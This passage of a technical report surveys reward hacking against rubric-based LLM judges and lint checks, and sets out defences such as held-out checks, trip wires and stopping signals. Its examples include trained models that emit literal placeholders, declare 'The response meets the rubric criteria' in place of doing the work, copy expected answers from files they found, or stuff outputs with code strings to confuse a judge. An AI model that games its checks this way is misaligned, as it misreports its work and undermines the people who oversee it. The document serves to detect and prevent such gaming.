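Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same medical questions with several rewards, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model with the original, using Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt without the rubric.

| Reward | Rubric score | Average length in characters | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
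| None (original model) | 22.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with more weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Putting more weight on things to avoid helped less than it should have if the balance of weights were the whole problem. However, a language model chose the new weights, and a larger shift might have had more effect. The two general criteria, which required the whole answer to be necessary and factually correct, probably had little influence because each RubricHub question has about 26 other criteria.

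FORK, the researchers' own method, checks every sentence instead. The judge decides which criteria each sentence helps to meet. Each criterion has one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so repeating a point four times gives each sentence a quarter of a credit. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with the ordinary rubric score:

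reward = 2 × precision × rubric score / (precision + rubric score)

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct, and a rubric score of 0.6. Its precision is 0.4 and its reward is 0.48. If the author cuts 10 useless sentences, the rubric score stays at 0.6, but precision rises to 0.8 and the reward to 0.69. The standard reward would not change.

This supports the broader version of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the standard reward doesn't penalise needless or false material. The comparison prompt favours short, accurate answers, which FORK also rewards, but GPT-5.4 still preferred the FORK model in 84.8% of comparisons with the other prompt. The effect was smaller in science, where the win rate was 38.6% with the standard reward and 61.5% with a version of FORK.

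*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the way the criteria are added up. To test this before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They compared an ordinary weighted sum with two versions that credit a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. One version kept the original wording, while the other rewrote each group and added a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel the group's credit.

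| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | Grouped, with faults that cancel credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the smallest figures may be noise. Under the weighted sum, an author could delete its most important advice, mention one more item and score about six points higher.

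Grouping the criteria was enough on its own to remove the reward for mentioning an item, but it barely changed the penalty for recommending a needless test. The two papers' explanations are therefore compatible, because regrouping the criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

The backup company could test its style sheet the same way before it optimises anything. Editors could take 50 approved pages, delete the most important warning from one copy of each and add a supported but useless sentence to another. If the judge gives the copy without the warning nearly the same score as the original, the author has little reason to keep the warning.

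## Whether two layers hold up better than one

A lint rule may catch a draft that the judge wrongly passes, and the judge may catch one that the lint rules miss. How much this helps depends on whether the two layers make the same mistakes, and on whether either of them checks what the author is neglecting.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the backup company checks each page for padding twice, once with a list of filler phrases and once with a judge, and each check wrongly passes 5% of padded pages. If the two checks' mistakes are independent, a padded page passes both only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. This protection weakens as the author gets more tries.

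| Padded drafts tried | Chance that at least one passes a single check | Chance that at least one passes both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The author has an even chance of a false pass after 14 drafts against one check, and after 277 drafts against two. The second check therefore makes a large difference to a team that picks the best of 20 drafts, but very little to a training run that grades a million.

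Real checks seldom make fully independent mistakes. If f is the false-pass rate of each check and c is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of bad drafts that pass both is

f² + c × f(1 − f)

| Correlation between mistakes | Bad drafts that pass both checks | At least one false pass in 20 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.39 | 2.1% | 35% |
| 1 | 5% | 64% |

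The figure of 0.39 is the average over all pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which compared the mistakes of nine model judges on 1,000 items with known labels. With that much overlap, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A phrase list and a judge work so differently that their mistakes probably overlap less than those of two judges, but the table shows that even a small overlap matters.

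### When one shortcut works on both layers

The two layers' errors overlap when the same feature makes both miss a problem. Suppose one padded draft in ten puts its padding in a bulleted list. The phrase list tends to miss it because short fragments rarely contain phrases such as "it's worth noting". The judge tends to miss it too, because most of the judges Soumik tested preferred formatted text to the same content in plain prose. Say each check wrongly passes 41% of these drafts and 1% of the other padded drafts. Each check's overall false-pass rate is still 5%, but 1.7% of padded drafts pass both, about seven times the rate for independent checks.

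Optimisation makes this much worse, because the author can learn to write the kind of draft on which both checks are weak. If it learns to put all its padding in lists, 17% of its padded drafts pass both checks, and 20 tries produce at least one false pass 97% of the time.

Adding text can have the same effect. It can lower the rate of flagged words, which matters when a lint rule measures that rate, and it gives the judge more to credit when most criteria reward including something.

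The company can use pages its editors have already labelled to check whether the phrase list and the judge miss the same padded pages. Suppose 200 of the pages are padded, and the phrase list wrongly passes 40 of them and the judge 30. If the mistakes were independent, about 6 pages would pass both (40 × 30 / 200). If 20 do, the editors should read those 20 to find out what they have in common. They should repeat the count on fresh drafts once the author has begun optimising, since the overlap may be much larger by then.

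This reasoning applies only where both layers look for the same fault, and for most of the style sheet they don't. No lint rule checks for an invented menu option, for example, so the company has only one layer against that fault. VerIF's ablation showed the danger of leaving a whole category of requirement unchecked: training on code verdicts alone made the author worse at soft constraints.

Separate layers can still help each other when one easily detects something the other tends to miss. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an example from story writing. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a rubric judge's scores, its count of repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58, where lower is better. Its stories also contained stray characters mid-sentence. Code could catch both faults with little compute. But the repetition count was never part of the reward, and an author rewarded for a low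 count might have learned to repeat its ideas in different words.

### Adding a check of the user's intent

In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow instructions using three kinds of check. Scripts tested the hard constraints, and a judge tested each soft constraint with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The judge then assessed whether the response did what the user wanted. For this intent check, it received the request without its strict constraints so that it would concentrate on the task.

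The reward required every check to pass:

R = V ∧ s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₘ ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

Here V is the intent check, the s terms are the scripts, the c terms are the judge's criteria and ∧ means "and". If any check failed, the reward was 0. To keep success from becoming too rare to learn from, the researchers had a model try each instruction eight times and kept only the instructions for which one to four responses passed.

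One of their examples shows why scripts need the extra check. A user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The script looks only for the brackets, so a model can pass by returning the placeholder `<<title>>` instead of a real title. In another case, a model had to say whether a restaurant review was positive or negative, using capital letters and at least two italic passages. It replied "IT IS \*ITALIC TEXT\* OF \*TEXT\* IS SO \*TEXT\* OF THE DAY", which meets both formatting rules but doesn't classify the review.

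To measure how often this happened, Guo and colleagues wrote trip wires, instructions that invite a known shortcut. Code then searched the responses for four patterns:

- a placeholder copied literally, such as `<<title>>` or `[name]`
- list entries with no real content
- a word or letter repeated to reach a required count
- section markers copied without any sections

The hack rate is the share of trip-wire instructions on which the response matched at least one of these patterns. The results never affected the reward, so training didn't teach the author to avoid the patterns.

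When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with scripts as the only check, its hack rate peaked at 65.74%. Adding the judge's criteria as a second layer, without the intent check, lowered the rate only slightly. This is probably because the criteria covered soft constraints in the instruction, such as tone, which a response can meet without completing the task.

The intent check did much more. Guo and colleagues credit it with cutting the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. They don't name the training run behind the 14.53%, so these figures don't show a fall from 65.74% to 7.60%. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the hacking. The intent check worked almost as well with a 7-billion-parameter model as with the usual 32-billion-parameter one.

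The same model usually ran the intent check and graded the soft criteria. This suggests that adding a question for the same judge can protect a stack better than adding a new kind of checker, if the question covers something nobody was checking. For the backup company, that question would be whether a reader who follows the page would get their file back, which none of its ten requirements covers directly.

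*Gaia2* (2026) describes a similar fix. During RL, an agent learned to put increasingly complex strings of code into its outputs, which confused the judge in its checker and produced false passes. Adding a general style check stopped this.

An intent check requires extra computing power. Guo and colleagues trained their smaller models on eight graphics processors and used eight more to run the judge. Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF partly to avoid querying an extra model like this throughout training. The trip wires can detect only the four kinds of shortcut that the researchers already knew, so a hack rate of 7.60% doesn't rule out other kinds.

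IFEval scores would not have revealed the hacking. Training without the intent check reached 90.0% despite a high hack rate. The best model trained with the full system scored 87.43%, and that model was much larger than Qwen2.5-7B.

### Making the judge show its evidence

In *OPD Before RL*, a study from Meta, Wang and colleagues used code to find suspicious answers and a judge to grade them again. They had prepared two models for RL. One learned to copy complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. The other wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both then trained on science questions, with Qwen3-32B scoring their answers against a rubric.

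The model that had copied answers learned to describe a good answer instead of writing one. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, while the other model, which wrote out the formulas, scored 0.648.

To find such answers, the researchers searched for phrases that mention the rubric or claim correctness. They sent every flagged answer back to the judge, Qwen3-32B, with a stricter prompt that told it to ignore claims of success and quote the text that met each criterion about content. They then removed the credit if a quotation was missing, or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

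| Preparation before RL | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matched token probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

For the model that had copied answers, the judge's second reading lowered the score to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it further to 0.404. Checking the quotations therefore accounts for only about 4% of the fall. Asking for them may have contributed more than that, because a judge that has to look for evidence may find none. The study changed the instructions and required quotations at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

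Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of quotations in their final comparisons, where GPT-4o-mini graded every answer. The judge had to give a line number with each quotation, and a script required the quoted words to match that line exactly, including capitals and punctuation. The judge could also cite the whole response as evidence, which left the script no quotation to check. A company that copies this method should allow that option only for criteria that concern the whole page, such as its structure.

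Regrading only the flagged answers makes the second model's result look stronger than it is. Almost all of its answers kept their original scores because they contained none of the listed phrases, and this procedure would have missed any shortcut that used other words. The second method also did better in the final comparisons, which didn't rely on phrases, but by much less. On the science questions, it scored 0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 against 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one. These comparisons used a different judge and different answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

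A different shortcut appeared when the larger model wrote the example answers without being told to maximise the score. The model trained to copy those examples later began to write outlines instead of full answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation", and the judge again gave full marks.

The researchers needed a new rule to catch this pattern. It flagged any answer with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. It wouldn't work for the backup company, where a good page is largely a list of instructions.

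In both cases the researchers applied the rules after training. The phrase list was never part of the reward, so the study doesn't show how long it would keep working if a model were trained against it. An author penalised for writing "meets the rubric criteria" could learn to make the same claim in words not on the list. The regrading prompt might keep working longer, because it excludes any unsupported claim, but nobody trained against that either.

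### Giving code the last word

Wahi argues that code should make the final decision, with a judge only advising. PROCTOR, which Wahi designed on this principle, improves prompts for models that review contracts, check compliance and assess code. The design followed failures such as one in which a placeholder prompt won because the software turned missing ratings into 3s.

In PROCTOR, one model diagnoses why a prompt is failing and another proposes a change. Code checks the proposal before a third model reviews it. By default, a proposal can contain at most one new example and two edited instructions. It can't tell the model to read files or run commands, and the prompt must keep its required output format. The third model can reject a proposal that passes these checks, but can't approve one that fails.

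After applying a change, the system runs the tests again and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen. In Wahi's notation, M is the result of the code checks, T is the reviewer's verdict and R is the measured pass rate. The system applies a change p to a prompt S only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

Over about 50 rounds of changes on ten sets of tests, Wahi logged 13 rejections.

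| Problem | Count | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| The change lowered the pass rate | 6 | Running the tests again |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 | Matching phrases in the new text |
| The change added too many examples | 2 | Counting them |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 | A person read the prompt |
| A model passed an impossible test | 1 | The impossible test |

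The largest group of prompt changes had passed both the code checks and the model reviewer. One of those changes cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Neither check could have reliably predicted this drop, because both examined only the proposed text, not how the changed prompt performed.

The two rejections for too many examples look like the result of poor coordination, since the models' instructions allowed three new examples and the code allowed only one. Wahi counts the placeholder among the rejections, but elsewhere says that the automatic check accepted it and only a human audit caught it. That leaves three cases in which checking a proposal with code clearly stopped something harmful. Three is a small number, but a check that uses almost no resources can be worth running even if it stops little.

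The impossible test was originally a mistake in a set of 47 contract tests. It expected the model to report a full stop in a standard opening passage as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract supports. Some models passed anyway by finding files of earlier results and copying the expected answers. They scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. On six sets of tests, models with access to the files always scored 100%, while the honest scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

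Wahi now recommends planting a test case that an author should not be able to pass without seeing the answer file, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The backup company could add a test where the engineer's notes give no version number but the answer file lists it as 7.3. A page that mentions version 7.3 almost certainly came from an author that had seen the answer file. This works however the author got access, but it only detects copied answers. It would not catch an author that writes to please the judge, and an author that recognised the planted case could fail it deliberately.

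PROCTOR's final test uses code to compare pass rates, but a judge decides whether each answer passes in two of the ten sets and assesses part of the answer in most of the others. When a prompt gained acceptance by using vocabulary the judge favoured, its measured pass rate rose, so the comparison would have kept the change. Only the reviewer, which is also a model, might have stopped it.

Some of the failures, like the placeholder's success, came from code. In another case, a program marked contracts as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the records, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. Following correct tax rules then began to count as a mistake, so the optimising model deleted those rules from its prompt.

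The reviewer also has weaknesses. It reads text written to persuade it, and a rejected proposal can return up to three times. The model that revises the proposal has the earlier objections, so a version that passes on the third try may be better or may just suit this reviewer. The check for instructions to read files can also miss instructions that are worded in an unfamiliar way.

PROCTOR's code-assessment judge shows why Wahi distrusts measurements on a small sample. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are included in the 54, it matched on about 41% of the rest. Engineers rated the 15, while a model tuned to their ratings rated the other 39, so some of the drop could come from this difference in the reference ratings.

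Rewriting the judge's criteria four times didn't improve its agreement on the full set. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories.

Wahi's paper is one person's field report on systems that nobody else can inspect. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, every model came from one family, and Wahi ran each measurement once. The failures are useful examples, but their numbers are weak evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere.

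### When the judge can overrule the code

Letting code make the final decision is a problem when it rejects good work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in mathematics, where code compares a model's answer with a known one. When the code accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But it rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because they were in an unexpected format. It did worse on harder questions and on answers from stronger models.

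They therefore tried the opposite of PROCTOR's order. A small model checked every answer the code had rejected and could accept it. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with each checker.

| Checker used as the reward | Best score | Signs of gaming during training |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 55.0 | None |
| Code, then an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | None |
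| Code, then the same model after training as a checker | 55.6 | After about 450 steps |

The specially trained checker was more accurate on ordinary answers than the model it came from, but it was easier to exploit. The author learned to get high scores from it with answers that had no mathematical content. The reward rose while the true quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The ordinary model was also easy to fool when the researchers attacked it directly. The researchers think the author trained against it was too weak to discover how.

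Accepting any answer that passes either layer reduces false alarms but lets more bad drafts through. If two independent checks each wrongly pass 5% of bad drafts, 9.75% get through, compared with 5% for one check. A stack's resistance to gaming therefore depends on how the layers are combined as well as on how many there are.

A third model in the study, xVerify-3B, showed no gaming as the second checker. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an author more to influence. Yet there is evidence that judges agree with people more often when they write out their reasoning first. Both findings may be right, since that evidence comes from ordinary text rather than text written to pass. But xVerify was also trained as a classifier, so the lack of written reasoning may not be what protected it.

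*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) proposes basing the reward for mathematics on the code verdict and using a model's score to add finer distinctions. Its examples show why neither check can simply replace the other. Strict code rejected correct answers over small differences in format, and OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, gave credit to partly correct sets of answers.

Code is well suited to checking mathematics, because matching the known answer is very close to what people want. Code can also safely make the final decision on some of the backup company's rules, such as those on broken links and supported versions. Rewording a page doesn't fix a broken link, and the supported version either matches the release record or doesn't. But for "not X but Y" contrasts, where code only picks out passages to check, the judge should decide.

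Authors can easily game lint rules, which is a reason not to let code approve a page but a weaker objection to letting code reject one. If the author finds a wording that the phrase list doesn't catch, the page still has to pass the judge, so the company is no worse off on that page than with the judge alone. A code veto does harm mainly by rejecting good pages and by leading the author to make awkward changes to pass. Both problems are small for a rule about broken links but can be large for a rule about style.

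### What nobody has tested

There appears to be no published study that trains an author against both a prose linter and a judge and measures how it games them. The closest is probably the work of Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of thousands of words. Their reward had three parts:

- a length score, which was 1 inside a target range and fell gradually outside it
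- a format score, which required the right structure and penalised repeated content
- a quality score from a model trained on human preferences

A 3,000-word essay, for example, had a target of 2,700 to 3,300 words. A model can easily reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so the researchers sensibly included a repetition penalty to close this loophole created by the length check. They also put the three scores on the same scale before averaging them, so that length couldn't outweigh quality just because its numbers were larger.

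The finished model did well in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and by people. But the main experiments varied the model's planning and earlier training while keeping the mix of rewards the same, so they don't show whether the length and format scores made the quality score harder to game. The quality model also didn't fully cover factual accuracy, and the length and format scores didn't check it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also comes close. It trained models for creative writing and counselling, adding penalties as new bad habits appeared, such as inflating a story by repeating its plot. However, a model detected the habits, so the study doesn't test a linter.

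The backup company could run a small version of the missing experiment without training anything. It would have the author write 20 drafts for each of 100 pages, then select one draft per page using only the lint rules, one using only the judge, and one using both. Editors would rate the selected pages without knowing which method had chosen them. A sample of 100 pages would be enough to detect a difference if 30% of the pages chosen by the judge alone were bad and 15% of those chosen by both were, but not if the figures were 20% and 15%. The company could then repeat the comparison after letting the author revise against each set of checks, since a second layer that helps with selection may help less once the author has seen its alerts.

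## Detecting gaming with checks the author never sees

The editors' ratings in that experiment are useful because they never influence the author. A team can hold back other checks in the same way, including lint rules, prompts and a second judge. If scores on the visible checks improve steadily and scores on the held-out ones don't, the author may be gaming the visible checks.

### Setting checks aside

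The procedure has four steps:

1. Before any optimisation starts, set aside some rules, some prompts and a reference judge, and write down what result will stop the run.
2. Run all the checks on the author as it is, and record the results.
3. Repeat the measurements at fixed intervals.
4. If the results meet the stopping condition, stop and go back to an earlier version of the author.

For lint rules, a random split works well. Suppose the backup company has a list of 60 filler phrases. It picks 40 at random for its linter and keeps the other 20 hidden. At the start, the author uses visible phrases 4 times and hidden ones twice per 1,000 words. Later the visible count falls to 0.2. If the hidden count has fallen to about 0.1, the author is using less stock filler in general. If it is still 2, the author has only learned to avoid the visible phrases. If it has risen to 4, the author is replacing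 visible phrases with hidden ones.

The company can set aside the engineer's notes for 200 pages as prompts and keep them out of the author's examples and training data. The reference judge should come from a different model family than both the author and the training judge, so that it is less likely to miss the same problems they do.

The baseline shows how much the two judges disagree about ordinary drafts, so the team won't later mistake that disagreement for gaming. Running it twice shows how much the scores vary by chance. A team that trains its author can measure every 20 or 25 training steps, and a team that only edits prompts can measure after each edit. The team has to set the stopping condition before the work starts, because people can easily explain away a bad result after weeks of work. Zhang, for example, set such a limit before training on weak program tests.

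### Two judges on the same answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose countering gaming by varying the criteria during training. To show the problem, they first trained the author model, Qwen3-8B, in the usual way on medical questions from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge.

Every 20 steps, the model answered the 1,000 questions in the hard part of HealthBench, none of which appeared in training. GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The researchers tracked four numbers:

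- the reference judge's score
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected
- the reward on the training questions, which shows whether a remedy has merely slowed training down

Both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. A second run, on science questions, followed the same pattern, but the reference score fell much more steeply.

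| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Average reference score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average gap between the judges, steps 400–600 | 40.3 points | 37.2 points |
| Average reward on training questions, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

A fixed bias in either judge can't produce this pattern. If the reference judge scores everything 10 points too low, its curve is 10 points lower throughout but still rises and falls at the same steps. Likewise, a training judge that scores everything 10 points too high has a higher curve with the same shape. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and check only whether the two curves move apart. If both scores always rose with quality, they would always move in the same direction, so when one rises and the other falls, at least one judge must be responding to something other than quality.

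The divergence doesn't show which judge that is. A judge can have a constant preference whose effect grows as the author changes. Suppose the reference judge takes 5 points off any answer with a bulleted summary. If the share of answers with one rises from 10% at step 240 to 90% at step 600, the average deduction grows from 0.5 to 4.5 points, and the reference score falls by 4 points even if the content is just as good. A preference of this size could explain all of the fall in the medical score, which was about 3 points, but not the fall in science, which was more than 20 points by step 600.

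Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the reference judge's errors change with the author. Their best evidence against this is that, late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran on until it hit the length limit. They also trained almost every version only once, so another run might peak at a different step.

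Checking a reference judge against people's labels helps only if the labelled texts include some written by an author optimising against the checks. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts' labels, but the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against those criteria. The backup company's editors should label drafts from the start of optimisation and from late in it, to see whether the reference judge's error rates have changed.

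The size of the fall also matters for the stopping condition. Stopping when the reference score dropped 5 points below its best would have ended the science run but probably not the medical one. Stopping at any drop would end training too early, because the best of many measurements is partly luck. The company could average the last three reference scores and stop when that average has fallen by more than the difference between the two baseline runs while the training judge's score has risen. It also needs to save a copy of the author at each measurement so it can return to the best one.

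### A stopping signal from the author's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose a stopping point without any reference judge. It uses the fact that their model wrote much better answers when it could see the criteria, which it couldn't during training. At each measurement, the model answers 300 questions ten times each with the criteria in its prompt. The same model then works out how likely each of these 3,000 answers is with the criteria in the prompt and without them. As in CALIF, the likelihood score ℓ is the average logarithm of the token probabilities. The self-internalisation gap is

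Δ = average of (ℓ without criteria − ℓ with criteria)

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the criteria are more likely when the model is given the criteria. Suppose the average score is −0.9 with the criteria and −1.4 without them, a gap of −0.5. If training later raises the second score to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The model now writes more like it was given the criteria, even when it wasn't.

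In each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference panel's score. The turning points are better evidence, since any two quantities that improve during most of a run will be strongly correlated. With the weak training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and in every run it was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's own score did not indicate when the panel's score peaked.

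The researchers also compared stopping points for three model sizes, all trained on medical questions with the weak judge. Stopping when the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best possible step, while stopping at the highest training score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. The method therefore worked, although stopping late lowered the panel score only slightly in these runs.

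They considered two other explanations for the gap closing. One was that answers written with the criteria got worse, but the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. The other was that all the answers were getting longer, but answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

The signal can't detect what the criteria leave out, because it measures only how closely the author's writing matches what the author would write to satisfy them. With the strong judge, the gap between the two kept closing until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The method also requires the author's token probabilities, which a company using a hosted model may not have. For help pages, the gap might be too small to track, since a style sheet contains far less of the answer than these medical criteria do.

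### Searching the training log

A team that hid no checks from the author may still be able to tell from its logs when gaming began. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, tested whether an agent could do this on the six runs in which a planted bias had led to hacking. For each answer, the log gave the training step, the prompt, the rubric and the total score. They had removed the separate rubric score, the bonus and anything else that would reveal the bias.

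The agent could read any step, keep notes on its hypotheses and write its own programs to count things. In successful cases, it compared early answers with late ones and guessed at a shortcut, such as closing with "feel free". It then counted how often the shortcut appeared to narrow down when it had become common.

The researchers compared the detector with a general coding agent, Claude Code, and with a simpler monitor that judged 16 steps separately, reading three answers from each. The table shows the average distance between each detector's estimate of when hacking began and the reference step, over the runs that detector flagged.

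| Detector | Average error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| CHERRL's agent, using Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, using Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, using Claude models | 45 to 70 | 0 of 6 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 72 | 3 of 6 |
| Step-by-step monitor that also saw the scores | 100 | 3 of 6 |

The best agent's estimate fell within the range of plausible starting steps in four of the six runs and was 5 and 6 steps early in the other two. Most of its total error came from the slow-spreading fixed format. The agent cost about five cents a run. The simpler monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, probably because a friendly closing line looks normal in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

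The test included only runs with hacking, so nobody knows how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also read each log after training had finished, when the shortcut was most obvious, so the results don't show that it could have given a warning in time. Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. For the run with the warm closing, its date was only 7 steps off, but it described the problem as padding with "meta-commentary", so a team that used that description to repair its checks might fix the wrong thing.

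In an exploratory trial with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps. It correctly reported hacking but put its start at step 631 instead of about 116. Someone reading a log by hand can make the same mistake by looking only at the latest high-scoring drafts.

### A trip wire for requirement 9

Unlike the methods so far, which look for any kind of gaming, a trip wire checks for one known shortcut. For example, requirement 9 in the style sheet is that each warning comes before the step it concerns. An author can meet it without helping the reader by leaving out the warnings, since a page without warnings can't have one in the wrong place. The author can also put every warning at the top, but readers may forget them before they reach the relevant steps.

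To test for both shortcuts, the company writes notes for a ten-step task in which step 7 permanently deletes everything in a folder called Outbox. The notes mention the folder only in connection with that danger. The warning has to name the folder no matter how the author words it, so code can search for the name.

| Where "Outbox" appears | Result |
|---|---|
| Just before step 7 | Good page, even if the name also appears earlier |
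| Only before step 1 | Shortcut: the warnings are all at the top |
| Nowhere | Shortcut: the warning is missing |
| Only in step 7 or later | Ordinary mistake: the warning comes too late |

One page is weak evidence of gaming, because an honest author can forget a warning. The company could write 40 sets of notes with different tasks, names and step numbers, then calculate the share of pages that use a shortcut, as Guo and colleagues do with their hack rate. If the author took a shortcut on 2 of the 40 pages at the start and on 14 later, the rate has risen from 5% to 35%, a rise very unlikely to be chance. Editors should first write a few good pages from the notes and confirm that none sets off the trip wire.

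The notes should look like ordinary work so that the author can't recognise the test. The results also have to stay out of the reward, or the author could learn to put an unusual folder name before the right step.

### When the measurements move apart

Suppose the company trains its author and tests it every 100 steps on the 200 held-out sets of notes. The figures in this table are invented. The judges' columns show the share of pages that pass. For the last column, editors compare each page with the original author's page from the same notes, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they would rather publish.

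| Step | Lint passes | Training judge | Reference judge | Editors prefer the new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% | 52% | – |
| 100 | 78% | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| 200 | 97% | 68% | 64% | 61% |
| 300 | 98% | 80% | 76% | 49% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% | 66% | 36% |

**Up to step 100**, everything improves, and editors usually prefer the new pages. There is no sign of gaming.

The lint pass rate rises by 19 points from step 100 to step 200, while the other measurements hardly move. The author has probably learned to reword or delete whatever triggers an alert. Some of the changes could be harmless corrections, such as removing a second top-level heading, so someone should read a sample of the pages that used to fail and now pass.

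From step 200 to step 300, both judges' scores rise by 12 points, but the editors' preference for the new pages disappears. The judges apply the same criteria, while the editors can consider anything. The most likely explanation is that the criteria leave out something the editors care about, such as how quickly a reader can find the right step. A better judge applying the same criteria wouldn't solve this problem.

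From step 300 to step 400, the training judge's score rises again while the reference judge's falls. The author is now probably exploiting the training judge's mistakes. The editors should read pages where the two judges disagree, which will also show whether the reference judge is the one making mistakes.

With 200 pages, chance could produce a difference of 9 or 10 points between two steps, so changes of one or two points aren't evidence of a real change. Using the same notes each time makes the comparisons somewhat more precise. Based on its own measurements, the company should go back to the version from step 100 or 200, although a team that looked only at lint passes and the training judge would choose step 400.

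### What reference judges and editors cost

Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini, and 25 times as much per output token. Grading every training draft at that price would be expensive, but occasional measurements are affordable. Suppose the company's training judge costs a tenth of a cent per page and grades 1,000 one-page drafts at each step, so 20 steps cost $20. If a reference judge that costs 20 times as much grades 200 pages every 20 steps, it adds $4. Using it for all the training drafts would cost $400.

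A team can also save money by using the reference judge only where it is needed. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to calculate the score that the author optimises and GPT-5 for parts of the true score. It uses GPT-5-mini for the parts of the true score that should be directly comparable with the optimised score. Differences on those parts can't come from using different judges, but the comparison can't reveal GPT-5-mini's own mistakes.

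Editors are the most expensive check, because 200 comparisons at five minutes each take about 17 hours. The company might ask for these comparisons once during training, before releasing a new version, and whenever the two judges start to disagree.

### How held-out checks wear out

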